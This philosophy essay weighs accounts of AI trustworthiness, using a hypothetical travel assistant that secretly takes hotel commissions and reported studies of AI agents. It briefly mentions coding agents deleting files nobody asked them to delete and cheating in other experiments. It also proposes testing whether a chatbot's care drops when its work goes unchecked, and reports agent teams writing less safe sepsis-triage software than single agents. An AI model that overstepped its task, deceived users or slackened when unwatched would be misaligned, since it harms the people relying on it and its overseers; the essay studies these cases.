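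Hieronymi's work on trust suggests what is wrong with this. She argues that the value of trusting is never the reason someone trusts a particular person to do a particular thing. Suppose a woman accused of a serious mistake at work tells a friend that she is innocent, and wants him to believe her. If he decides to act as though she were innocent for the sake of their friendship, he is giving her the benefit of the doubt, which is less than trust. The more someone has to rely on the importance of trusting, the less he trusts. Hieronymi isn't discussing AI, but her point applies there too. A patient who follows a detector's advice because society needs people to accept AI has entrusted herself to it without fully trusting it. Evidence about the detector itself would support her trust.

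It might be very useful if patients believed that a detector was 99 per cent accurate, but this is no evidence that it is. Similarly, even if it would be useful for detectors to be capable of trustworthiness, that is no evidence for an account on which they are. Kelp and Simion have a second argument that doesn't depend on usefulness. They say that it is rational for a patient to trust a good diagnostic system and that a theory should explain why. This is a legitimate demand, but Ryan and Hatherley would say that the patient is rationally relying on the system, so it has force only for those who already agree that her attitude is trust.

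Kelp and Simion anticipate the suggestion that reliance is enough, and answer that people may be unwilling to rely on AI they don't trust. That may be true, but the reason matters. If patients hold back because they doubt the detector's accuracy, they need to see its results, and calling it "trustworthy" adds nothing to those. But an account on which trustworthiness never required caring won't reassure patients if they hold back because a machine doesn't care what happens to them, since it doesn't address that worry.

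Usefulness would be relevant to a different question, which is how people *ought* to use the word from now on. Astronomers and lawyers redefine words for practical reasons, and philosophers could too. But the practical reasons don't all favour Kelp and Simion. Ryan argues that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to see it as human and lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. Zanotti and colleagues prefer to keep the term but give it a meaning distinct from trust between people, one that covers the ethically important choices in how people design and use AI. A hospital that wanted patients to accept a good detector, and also to know whom to hold responsible if it failed, would have practical reasons both for and against calling it trustworthy.

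## Whether trustworthiness depends on the relation to the person relying

A requirement weaker than goodwill might still show that trustworthiness is more than a disposition to meet obligations. In 1996 Karen Jones tied trust to the other person's goodwill. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* (2012), she argues that trustworthy people need only be competent and respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. On this view, trustworthiness is always towards someone. Simion and Kelp's definitions mention a system, a task and the system's obligations, but not anyone who relies on it.

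### Responding to being counted on

Jones starts by asking why people need the concept of trustworthiness. They can't do everything alone, so they depend on things and on each other. Someone who lives by a river can build an embankment, but the river can't take her plans into account. Dogs can anticipate what other dogs will do. Humans can also recognise that someone else's plan will fail without their help, and treat this as a reason to help. Jones thinks that "reliable" already covers rivers and dogs, and that people need "trustworthy" to pick out this further ability and encourage it.

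In the basic form she defines, B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and would take the fact that A is counting on her there as a compelling reason to act. To count on someone is to plan around an expectation that will leave one worse off if it turns out false. A compelling reason is one that other reasons do not easily outweigh, though an emergency might.

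The definition also explains why philosophers have attributed so many different motives to trustworthy people. A friend's affection and a doctor's conscientiousness can both lead someone to treat "he's counting on me" as a reason. Fear cannot, because a frightened person is responding to the threat of punishment. If she believed she could safely let the other person down, his dependence would no longer move her. Self-interest cannot either, for the same reason. Jones illustrates this with a merchant and an army officer in *The Brothers Karamazov* who profit together from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, the merchant keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

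The disposition account can attribute these failures to a weak disposition, as it can with the employer who fears the law. The two accounts disagree when someone's disposition to meet their obligations is strong but has nothing to do with anyone's reliance. Suppose a lighthouse keeper lights the lamp from Monday to Saturday because his contract requires it, and would do so even if no ship ever passed. On Sundays he leaves it dark, even when he knows that sailors are counting on it. The disposition account implies that he is trustworthy at lighting the lamp. On Jones's account, he isn't trustworthy to the sailors, because their dependence doesn't move him. Sailors can safely steer by his lamp six nights a week, which seems enough to call him trustworthy at his job. But if the contract has gaps, they have good reason to want a keeper who responds to their dependence, because responsiveness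 matters most where no obligation applies.

A responsive person also has to notice who is counting on her and for what. Jones points out that people who notice too little let others down without realising it, while those who see dependence everywhere become meddlesome. The second mistake resembles that of the coding agents that deleted files nobody had asked them to delete.

Jones calls a person richly trustworthy if she also signals reliably what others can count on her for. She has to do this through her actions, because if she only says "trust me", people who don't already trust her will ask why they should. To signal well, she has to know the limits of her own competence and what other people will take as a sign of it. Without such signals, her trustworthiness is of no use to people who have no other way to discover it.

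It is doubtful whether AI systems can meet even the basic condition. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* repeats Al's argument that AI does not respond to trust as humans can. This is plainly true of a tumour detector, but it is less obvious with a chatbot, because a user can type that she is counting on the answer, which may change the answer she gets.

Researchers could draw on Jones's treatment of fear to test what such a change amounts to. They could give a chatbot the same request with and without saying that the user depends on the result, and also vary whether the instructions mention that somebody will check the work. If the extra care disappeared when the instructions didn't mention checking, the chatbot would resemble the frightened person. If the care remained, the chatbot would at least be outwardly responsive to the user's dependence,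 whether or not it has reasons.

### Trustworthy to whom?

In *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022) distinguish three kinds of account by how many things a statement about trustworthiness must mention. A one-place account allows a party to be trustworthy without qualification. On a two-place account, a party is trustworthy *to* somebody. A military drone, for instance, is trustworthy to its own side but not to the enemy. A three-place account adds the matter in question, since a patient might trust a dentist with her teeth but not with her secrets. Jones's account has three places, while the disposition account relates a party to a matter but leaves out the truster.

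A definition without a place for the truster can still describe someone who is trustworthy to one person and not to another. Suppose Jane keeps Sarah's secrets but not Bill's. Kelp and Simion can treat these as two tasks and say that Jane is trustworthy at keeping Sarah's secrets and, if she promised Bill the same, untrustworthy at keeping his. Jones's claim that Jane must keep Sarah's secrets *because* Sarah is counting on her is harder to express this way.

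Smart and colleagues defend a one-place account. They write about national identification systems, which have to serve whole populations with conflicting interests. They compare trustworthiness to being good at promising, which they, like Hawley, think takes caution as well as diligence. Someone who promises to repay a loan she cannot afford is not a good promisor, even if she then wins the lottery and repays it. The drone has given the enemy no reason to count on it, so it doesn't let the enemy down. Similarly, if Bill tries to trust Jane with a secret and she tells him plainly that she won't keep it, she hasn't betrayed him.

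On their account, a trustworthy party minimises the errors in what people expect of it, either by doing what they expect or by correcting the expectation. It is trustworthy without qualification if it gives all these errors equal weight. This explains why turning down someone's trust needn't be untrustworthy, but it sets a low standard. A system that told everybody to expect nothing would make no errors, like Simion and Kelp's self-driving car that accepts no commitments.

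Not everyone can correct all the expectations that others have of them, either. Jones describes a spy within a genocidal enemy's command. The enemy counts on her to advance its cause, and a liberation army counts on her to stop it. If she warned the enemy not to count on her, she would fail the liberation army. So she can be trustworthy to one side only by being untrustworthy to the other. Jones concludes that trustworthiness is not a virtue. Being trustworthy to one person can require failing another, whereas honesty never requires a lie. An AI system that secretly serves one party while another relies on it is in the spy's position, though it usually lacks her excuse that the side she deceives is genocidal.

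### Two assistants with the same record

Suppose two AI travel assistants, Cedar and Elm, are equally disposed to complete the tasks users assign, and with each, 90 trips out of 100 go as the user asked. But only Cedar adjusts to what a particular user depends on, tells her its limits, and puts her interests first when they conflict with those of the company that offers it to the public. If trustworthiness is only the strength of the disposition to do assigned tasks, Cedar is more useful than Elm but no more trustworthy.

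The first possible difference between Elm and Cedar is that Cedar adjusts to the person relying on it. Nadia asks for the cheapest flight arriving on Tuesday and mentions that her father is having an operation that afternoon. Elm books a flight that lands at eleven at night. Cedar asks whether she would pay £20 more to arrive in the morning. Cedar is clearly more useful, but whether it is more trustworthy depends on what the task was. Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, describes an expert colleague with an impressive record who can't tailor her expertise to what a project needs, and counts this inability as a lack of competence. By the same reasoning, if the task was to get Nadia where she needed to be, Elm is less competent at it than Cedar, so the two dispositions weren't equal after all. If the task was only to find the cheapest flight, Elm did it perfectly.

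Telling users about limits is harder to dismiss as a mere convenience. With each assistant, 10 trips out of 100 go wrong. Suppose Cedar warns the user beforehand about 8 of those 10, for instance because it can't check the visa rules, and never gives a false warning. Elm warns about none. If users go ahead whenever they get no warning, Cedar fails them on 2 trips out of 92, or one in 46, and Elm on one in 10. Both assistants are equally disposed to complete trips, with a strength of 0.90, but users can rely on Cedar's unqualified bookings far more safely than on Elm's.

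Too many warnings would reduce the benefit. If Cedar also warned about 20 trips that would have gone well, it would still let users down on only 2 of the 72 trips without a warning, but they would have to double-check 28 trips. A system that warned about everything would never let users down, but it wouldn't help them either, because they would have to double-check everything.

Elm's silence about visas can mislead customers even though Elm never claimed to check them. Jones observes that people constantly signal what others can count on them for, whether they like it or not, because of shared understandings about roles. When a travel agent confirms a booking without comment, customers assume they will be able to make the trip, and Elm's silence has much the same effect.

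The assistants differ most clearly when there is a conflict of interest. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, although its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. Suppose Nadia asks for a hotel near the station for under £150. One hotel costs £110. Another is no better, but costs £140 and pays Elm's operator a commission. Cedar books the first and Elm books the second. Both have completed the task, but if a human travel agent secretly did what Elm did, his client would call him untrustworthy, not merely less useful than his competitors.

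If Elm told Nadia beforehand that it favours hotels that pay, she could allow for this or book elsewhere. Elm would then be more like a salesman. It would be less useful to her than Cedar but needn't be untrustworthy. Smart and colleagues' account explains this well, because the disclosure corrects her expectation.

Systems can therefore be equally disposed to complete assigned tasks and still differ in trustworthiness, so trustworthiness is not just reliability at such tasks. This does not yet refute the disposition account, which is about obligations rather than assigned tasks, because Elm may have had an obligation to Nadia that it failed to meet.

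### What assistants owe to users and operators

Manzini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose that a trustworthy assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and must be aligned with its users' values and interests. This requires developers who are competent to build such an assistant and who have the motives and commitments to align it with users. The researchers point out that developers usually have some incentive to serve users, who might otherwise go elsewhere, but that the pursuit of profit may also give them reason to act against users' interests. Users often can't tell which incentive the developers followed, because they don't know what the assistant was optimised for.

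These requirements count against Elm, but requiring alignment with a user's interests is too broad in one way. Nadia has an interest in eating well and saving for retirement, but a travel assistant would be meddling if it refused to book her a hotel because of its famous pastry shop. Jones's account avoids this problem by limiting trustworthiness to what the person is counting on. Manzini and colleagues also leave open whose interests and values should guide an assistant, since what a user wants may harm her or somebody else.

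Assistants also cannot put every user first. Manzini and colleagues describe assistants competing for the same concert tickets, or choosing a restaurant for people with different tastes. If two users each have an assistant and only one ticket is left, each assistant can be trustworthy to its own user by trying to get it. A single assistant acting for both users would need a fair way to choose between them, and could reasonably disappoint one. A three-place account can describe this difference because it includes what each person was entitled to count on.

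Operators also have legitimate claims. An airline can reasonably have its assistant sell only its own flights, since customers expect this and can look elsewhere. It may also tell the assistant not to discuss politics. But if the airline tells the assistant to hide a passenger's right to a refund, it is using the assistant against the person relying on it. As a rough principle, an operator may limit what an assistant does for users but may not secretly use it against them. This principle does not settle hard cases, such as a discount that the assistant mentions only if the customer asks, but it explains why an assistant can be trustworthy to a user without always giving her what she prefers.

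When Manzini and colleagues wrote, assistants that could act for people across many domains did not yet exist, so their examples were predictions. Erickson (2026), among others, has since raised similar concerns about chatbots that befriend users while serving somebody else. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) instead attribute trustworthiness to a network of relations in which people still play a fundamental part, not to the artefact alone.

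### People who never chose the system

Unlike Nadia, who can stop using Elm, a family whose case goes through a child welfare screening tool can't stop the tool from scoring it. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, focus on such "qualification problems", in which someone must decide whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. They hold that a trustworthy system for these decisions is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts that govern the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both.

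The requirement to respond to the facts of a case fits the family's situation better than Jones's requirement to respond to reliance. Jones allows that people sometimes have no choice but to count on something they gravely doubt, so the parents can count on the tool in her sense. But their counting on a low score is no reason to give them one, and a tool that treated it as a compelling reason would fail to protect children. Jones could answer that roles rule out some reasons, as when someone who distributes famine relief must ignore that an applicant is her daughter. The parents could then count on the tool only for a correct and fair assessment. That answer is sensible, but it depends on the norms of the role rather than on what anyone is counting on.

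Suppose the family's file records three missed medical appointments, and the father missed them because he was in hospital himself. If such explanations are rare, a tool could ignore them all and still predict well on average. The family would still have a complaint, because the tool ignored something that mattered in their case.

Disclosing limits also helps people less when they can't leave. If the tool's reports stated that it often made mistakes about families like theirs, the parents would expect less of it but would be just as exposed to its mistakes. On Smart and colleagues' account, correcting the expectation would be enough. Public evidence helps more, because a supervisor, a court or a journalist could use it to challenge the score or the tool itself.

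Purves and colleagues think that only systems used for qualification decisions can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. They don't want to apply these words to mere tools or reserve them for full moral agents. But the restriction seems too narrow, since Elm treats Nadia in an untrustworthy way even though it doesn't decide whether she qualifies for anything.

### Rewriting the conditions as obligations

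Kelp and Simion can accept all these verdicts as verdicts about obligations. Travel assistants ought to disclose their limits and ought not to take secret commissions. Elm isn't disposed to meet either obligation, so it is less trustworthy than Cedar on their account too. A screening tool ought to consider the father's hospital stay. They have already answered Choi this way, arguing that extra kindness either is an obligation or makes no clear difference to trustworthiness. They could argue the same about each of Jones's conditions.

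The disposition account can capture most of what Jones wants if relying on someone can give them an obligation. Suppose the lighthouse keeper acquires an obligation to light the lamp whenever a ship is counting on it. If he leaves it dark on Sundays, he fails by the disposition account too. If he lights it only because his new contract requires this, Jones would still say that he lacks the right reason. But the sailors lose nothing as long as he would light it just as dependably whatever happened. Having the right reason seems even less important for an AI system, whose reasons are hard to establish.

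But the same method works for any condition. If Baier thinks trustworthiness requires goodwill, a defender can add an obligation to have goodwill. If someone thought trustworthy systems must be painted blue, the defender could add an obligation to be blue. When defenders can add obligations as needed, the claim that trustworthy systems are disposed to meet their obligations is compatible with every rival theory.

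On the disposition account, Cedar is trustworthy because it is disposed to do what it ought to do. If the only reason for saying that assistants ought to disclose their limits is that trustworthy assistants do so, the explanation would also be circular, because the obligation would depend on the trustworthiness it is meant to explain.

The rewriting is legitimate when we can establish the obligation without first deciding whether the system is trustworthy, and when we could have found that there was no obligation. If a law requires assistants to reveal paid placements, for example, anyone can look it up and may find that it doesn't apply to a particular case. An obligation established this way helps explain why Elm is untrustworthy.

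In *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, Clark (2024) proposes a source of obligations that meets this standard. Clark observes that people can offer others their own reliability as a reason to act. Someone who says "leave the car at home, I'll drive you" gives her friend a reason to leave the car. According to Clark, anyone who suggests a reason to another person must consider it a good one for that person. Since people can often control whether they are reliable, those who make such an offer are obliged to make their reliability a good reason. This kind of trustworthiness is the ability to recognise these obligations, reason about them properly and act on them.

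If Elm's operator advertises that Elm finds the best hotel for each traveller, the operator invites Nadia to rely on that claim. The secret commission makes the invitation a bad reason for her to rely on it. A bare list of hotels and prices, with no claim that they were chosen for her, would create no such obligation, so the account does not apply to everything. It is also relational, because the obligation depends on who invited whom to rely on what.

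However, Clark's account doesn't cover everyone. Nobody invited the family to rely on the screening tool, so the tool's obligation to consider their circumstances must have another source. Clark thinks trustworthiness takes many forms because people are vulnerable in many ways, and would presumably say that the family needs another form. Clark also requires that whoever has the obligation understand their social position and be able to reason about what they owe, and argues that organisations can meet this requirement. The company behind Elm may therefore owe Nadia an honest booking even if Elm itself owes her nothing.

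### Whether functions can supply the obligations

If invitations can create obligations, trustworthiness could still be a disposition to meet obligations. But that wouldn't be enough to defend Simion and Kelp's more specific view, which derives an AI system's obligations from its functions.

If Elm's designers never intended it to warn users, its design gives it no obligation to do so. If they intended it to favour hotels that pay, its design even requires it to favour them. So if the obligation to warn depended on design, the assistants from which users most need protection would not have it.

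The history of travel assistants looks more promising, because Simion and Kelp hold that norms from history override norms from design. Travellers notice when an assistant leaves them stranded at a border, and some will switch to one that gives warnings. Giving warnings may therefore help explain why travel assistants still exist, and if so, Elm malfunctions when it gives none.

But users' choices can only favour what users notice. Nadia sees a decent hotel within her budget and never learns about the cheaper one. If 100,000 travellers each overpay by £30 this way, they lose £3 million in total, and none of them has a reason to switch. The operator earns a commission on every booking, which gives it a reason to keep offering the assistant. If anything, this history favours steering users towards hotels that pay commission.

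The three possible sources give these answers about Elm:

| Possible obligation | Elm's design | The history of assistants | An invitation to rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust to what a user depends on | Only if its designers intended it | Probably, since users notice the difference | Only if the operator offered personal advice |
| Disclose limits | Only if its designers intended it | Probably, since users notice when trips fail | Yes, if a confirmed booking implies that the trip will work |
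| Refuse secret commissions | No, if its designers wanted the commissions | Doubtful, since users rarely find out | Yes, if the operator offered to find the best hotel for the user |

Simion and Kelp's own example of credit scoring also suggests that an AI system's obligations don't all come from its functions. They require explanations because of what rejected applicants need, and applicants would have the same need even if credit-scoring systems had always stayed in use without explaining anything.

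Nyrup proposes deriving a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role. On this proposal, Elm would be obligated to refuse the commission, because a human travel agent shouldn't secretly take money to steer a client. Kelp and Simion could add this obligation to their account and get the right verdict, but they would then be relying on a moral view about what travel agents owe their clients. Nobody could learn that from Elm's design or the history of travel assistants.

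## Whether the people and institutions around a system are part of its trustworthiness

The company behind an assistant like Elm owes users an honest booking, even though the assistant itself may owe them nothing. Song's network account, proposed in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, builds on this difference between AI systems and the people around them. Engineers design a system, a company sells it, professionals use it, and laws and courts deal with the harm it causes. Song looks for goodwill in these people and institutions rather than in the technology.

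### What a trustworthy network needs

As Kelp and Simion summarise the account, people can and should trust a network if the parts capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable. In a breast-screening service, the detector has to find tumours reliably, and the engineers and doctors have to care about the patients. In a 2024 talk, Song included well-established social systems for using AI as a further condition.

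The detector therefore cannot be trustworthy, because it lacks goodwill, but the service can be. Song can agree with Ryan that the detector is only reliable and still tell patients that the service is trustworthy.

Song and colleagues add that only people can meet some of the usual requirements for trustworthy AI. An algorithm doesn't answer for a wrong diagnosis or decide who may see the scans. This is a good argument for looking beyond the technology, and it helps explain why privacy was so hard to derive from a detector's function, since keeping scans private is mostly the hospital's job.

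They also want an account that suits more than one culture. In the Confucian tradition, a person with *xin*, or trustworthiness, judges whether keeping a commitment is still right. Someone who promised to help a friend should refuse after learning that the friend has committed murder. Software may lack this kind of judgement, but the people in the network can have it.

### Betrayal and injustice

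Song criticised the disposition account for implying that AI systems can betray us. Kelp and Simion reply that her own account has a similar implication. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and we can trust networks, then networks can betray us. That seems no more or less plausible than betrayal by an AI system.

Song has a partial answer, because a network contains people. If a company hides its detector's failures, patients may say that the screening service betrayed them, and they can name who did it. Caltagirone and colleagues draw a related contrast between institutions, which essentially consist of human beings, and machines, which only have human beings behind them. But if the service betrays patients only when somebody in it does, the patients seem to be trusting those people and relying on the detector, as Ryan and Hatherley would say. If the network itself betrays them,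 it presumably needs a will of its own. A committee might have one, but engineers, doctors and judges who have never met hardly form one.

Kelp and Simion also object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every device works. Suppose a screening service invites every woman on a family doctor's list. In one district 95 per cent of women are on a list, and in another, where people move often, only 60 per cent are. The detector finds 95 per cent of tumours in the women it screens from either district. If every invited woman attends, the service finds about 90 per cent of tumours in the first district and 57 per cent in the second. According to Kelp and Simion, Song's account wrongly implies that people can and should trust such a network.

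The objection shows that goodwill and reliability are not enough. Song could reply that real goodwill includes finding out whom the service leaves out, but well-meaning people can look for such gaps and still miss them.

This objection is slightly awkward for Kelp and Simion, though, since they hold that promoting conspiracy theories doesn't make YouTube's recommender any less trustworthy. If that harm doesn't count against trustworthiness, it isn't obvious why injustice should. They can answer that Song claims people *should* trust the network, and that they distinguish being trustworthy from being someone others ought to trust. On their own account, the screening service is untrustworthy if it has an obligation to reach women in both districts, which it probably does if its function is to screen the whole city.

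### Minimum standards for a network

Song and colleagues revised the account because it gave no method for judging a network with some good parts and some bad ones. They sort the parts into four kinds: the technology, the companies that develop it, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal systems that deal with harm. Each kind should have its own attributes; for example, the technology should be reliable, while companies should have goodwill and be transparent.

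They reject two simpler ways of combining the scores. A weighted sum requires someone to put goodwill and accuracy on one scale and choose the weights. A strict ranking compares networks on the most important attribute and considers the next one only to break a tie, so a tiny gain in reliability can outweigh a huge loss of competence. Their own method has four steps:

1. Rank the parts of the network and their attributes by importance, for example with the technology first, then the companies, then the professionals.
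2. Set a minimum for each attribute that suits the context. A medical system might need to be more than 95 per cent reliable, but a system that sorts job applications could manage with less.
3. Convert each score into a value, using a separate formula for each attribute. They suggest squaring the score for reliability, so that small losses near the top matter more, taking the square root for goodwill, and leaving competence as it is.
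4. If any high-priority attribute falls below its minimum, count the network as untrustworthy. Otherwise, add up the values.

Here are three screening networks with invented scores, on the assumption that all three attributes have high priority:

| | Minimum | Hazel | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the detector | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Goodwill of the company | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
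| Competence of the doctors | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Plain sum of the scores | | 2.50 | 2.51 | 2.90 |
| Result of the four steps | | 2.62 | 2.58 | Untrustworthy |

Rowan has the highest plain sum, but its detector falls below the minimum, which disqualifies it under this method. Hazel's total is 0.96² + √0.64 + 0.90, or about 2.62, which is higher than Maple's. Under a strict ranking, Maple would have come first because its detector is slightly better.

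The minimums are the most useful part of the method, because they prevent kind engineers and excellent doctors from making up for a poor detector. Simion and Kelp's definition similarly doesn't allow strength at one task to make up for weakness at another. The formulas are harder to defend. Without them, Maple would be ahead of Hazel by 0.01. Song and colleagues' choice of formulas seems as subjective as the weights in a weighted sum, which they criticize for being subjective.

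Song and colleagues compare two networks for detecting breast cancer. In the first, the detector is about 95 per cent accurate, but its developers are not open about its faults, the doctors often lack the training to interpret its results, and no clear law settles who is liable. In the second, the detector is less than 70 per cent accurate, but the developers admit its faults and the law protects patients. Song and colleagues class both networks as untrustworthy and rank the second lower, because their method puts reliability first. They accept that many people would prefer the second network, with its honest developers. One of their replies is that an inaccurate detector could still be highly reliable within narrow limits, if its developers state those limits clearly.

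### Whether the revision answers the injustice objection

Fairness is one of the attributes in the revised account, so an unjust network could fail for being unfair. That depends on what the fairness score measures. If it rates each part separately, based on whether the company removed bias from its model and whether the law forbids discrimination, the service that neglects one district could pass. If it compares how the whole service treats the two districts, the service fails, because 57 per cent is far below 90.

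When Song and colleagues explain fairness, they mostly discuss what companies do about biased models, which suggests checking only one part of the network. They also don't settle whether fairness is a high-priority attribute, so a network might be able to make up for unfairness with better scores elsewhere. Their method could answer the objection only if they gave fairness high priority and measured it across the whole network. Good parts would then not be enough to make a network trustworthy, although they were enough in Song's original account.

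Adding up the parts creates a related problem. Song and colleagues call trustworthiness an "emergent property" of the network, but a sum gives each part the same value whatever the others are like. They discuss an alternative, the Choquet integral, which assigns values to combinations. In their illustration, the technology has a value of 0.35 alone and the developers 0.20, but together they have a value of 0.75, not the sum of 0.55. For the unjust service, the combination should presumably have a lower value than its parts. Song and colleagues leave this approach for later work because nobody has a principled way to choose the numbers.

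### Trust by analogy and trust as a relationship

Caltagirone and colleagues argue that AI can be called trustworthy only by analogy with trust between people. The word "healthy" is a traditional example of this kind of analogy. A diet is called healthy because it keeps people healthy, though the diet itself has no health. Similarly, they argue, someone who trusts an AI system's output is really trusting the process that produced it and the people who organised that process. They deny that even sophisticated AI is trustworthy in itself, partly because calling it so moves responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

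The analogy explains why people care who made a system, but trustworthy people can build bad detectors. A patient who learns that the engineers are honest and diligent has some evidence that their detector works, but test results would be better evidence.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance*, by Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), argues that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards is not enough to make a system trustworthy. It treats trustworthiness as a relation that people experience, and trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates, such as the one between a patient and developers she will never meet. It draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that people are persons through their relationships with others, and recommends that developers work with communities over a long period.

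Defining trustworthiness as something people experience risks confusing it with trust, because a swindler's victims may experience an excellent relationship. But Amugongo and colleagues handle the screening example better than the other accounts do. They hold that mistrust can be a legitimate response to structural injustice rather than a failure to be corrected. Women in the neglected district have good reason to mistrust the service, however kind its staff are. If the developers had consulted these women early on, they would probably have learned that many had no family doctor, which neither testing the detector nor examining anyone's motives would have revealed.

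### Causes and parts

The people and institutions around an AI system could matter to its trustworthiness in two ways. The causal claim is that they produce, maintain and provide evidence of the system's disposition to meet its obligations. For example, careful engineers build better detectors, and inspectors notice when one starts to fail. The constitutive claim is that the qualities of these people and institutions are part of the system's trustworthiness, as a roof is part of a house.

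Caltagirone and colleagues make a causal claim and a constitutive claim without clearly separating them. The causal claim is that a model's reliability depends largely on how people designed it. The constitutive claim is that trustworthiness is a property of a network and not of the artefact alone. The causal claim is surely true, but it is also true of ordinary artefacts such as kettles, and it does not establish the constitutive claim.

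Simion and Kelp can accept the causal claim without changing their definition. Only the constitutive claim conflicts with their view that a strong enough disposition is sufficient for trustworthiness.

We can test the constitutive claim by keeping the disposition fixed and changing the people. Suppose two hospitals use identical tumour detectors from different companies. One company cares about patients, and the other cares only about avoiding lawsuits. This difference matters in practice because the second company may release a careless update when it thinks nobody will sue. But suppose both companies have closed and nobody will ever update either detector. A patient then has no reason to prefer one detector over the other for finding her tumour. The first company's goodwill mattered only while it could affect how the detector worked, which supports the causal claim.

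The answer changes if she asks about the screening service. The service includes doctors and a complaints procedure, so their qualities are part of its trustworthiness. In Song and colleagues' first example, an untrained doctor may dismiss a tumour that the accurate detector has flagged, in which case the service fails even though the detector worked. The disposition account can describe this too, by treating the service as the party with the obligations. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "AI" in "trustworthy AI" refers to the detector or to the service.

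The remaining disagreement is over goodwill. Song and colleagues propose that companies and professionals share strict liability for harm from AI, so they would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. They compare this to the rule that manufacturers of a defective product pay according to market share when nobody can tell whose product caused an injury. Shared strict liability might make a company that cares only about money as dependable as a kind one. Goodwill would still help where the law has gaps, but that again suggests it matters as a cause.

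### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how much a group's arrangement affects its behaviour. They compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

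No agent could both stay within the budget and catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The test included 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients, or half the sepsis cases at best. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27, which would have raised the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445.

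Teams usually gave up more than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. As with the cheating in Vaid's experiments, tests of a model on its own poorly predicted how it would behave in a group.

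The researchers then reorganised the teams. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, worked with three of the five models. A written safety specification from the project manager helped modestly and inconsistently. Only a safety lead and a specification together reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents.

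Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the program. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed less often that it was missing sick patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Teams with a safety lead scored 26 points higher on safety than ordinary teams, but only 6 points higher after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The lead therefore seems to help mainly by making sure that somebody tests the complete program, notices the problem and fixes it. With the same controls, the advantage from the specification fell only from 15 points to 14. The researchers suggest that the specification makes agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

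This explanation is less certain than the effect of the safety lead itself. The researchers used an AI model to identify the three behaviours in transcripts and gave it each run's final result, which may have biased its labels. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

The results support the causal claim. The same model produced safer or more dangerous software depending on how the researchers divided responsibility, largely because the division changed what the agents did. The results don't support the constitutive claim, because an experiment that measures only behaviour cannot show that trustworthiness includes anything besides a disposition to behave well. This is still true if we treat the whole team as a single system, with the safety lead as one of its parts, because the researchers would still have measured that system's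 disposition.

The results also count against the idea that good parts are enough to make a good network. Anthropic had trained every agent to behave safely, the agents shared a goal, and none had a role that conflicted with the others', yet they did worse together than alone. Telling every programmer to take responsibility, which is about as close as a prompt can come to giving each part more goodwill, helped less than giving one agent that job and the power to do it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and teams of people may behave differently. But a screening service could have the same weakness if its engineers, doctors and clerks each look after only their own part. A person responsible for the whole path from invitation to treatment would have a reason to count the women who never received a letter.
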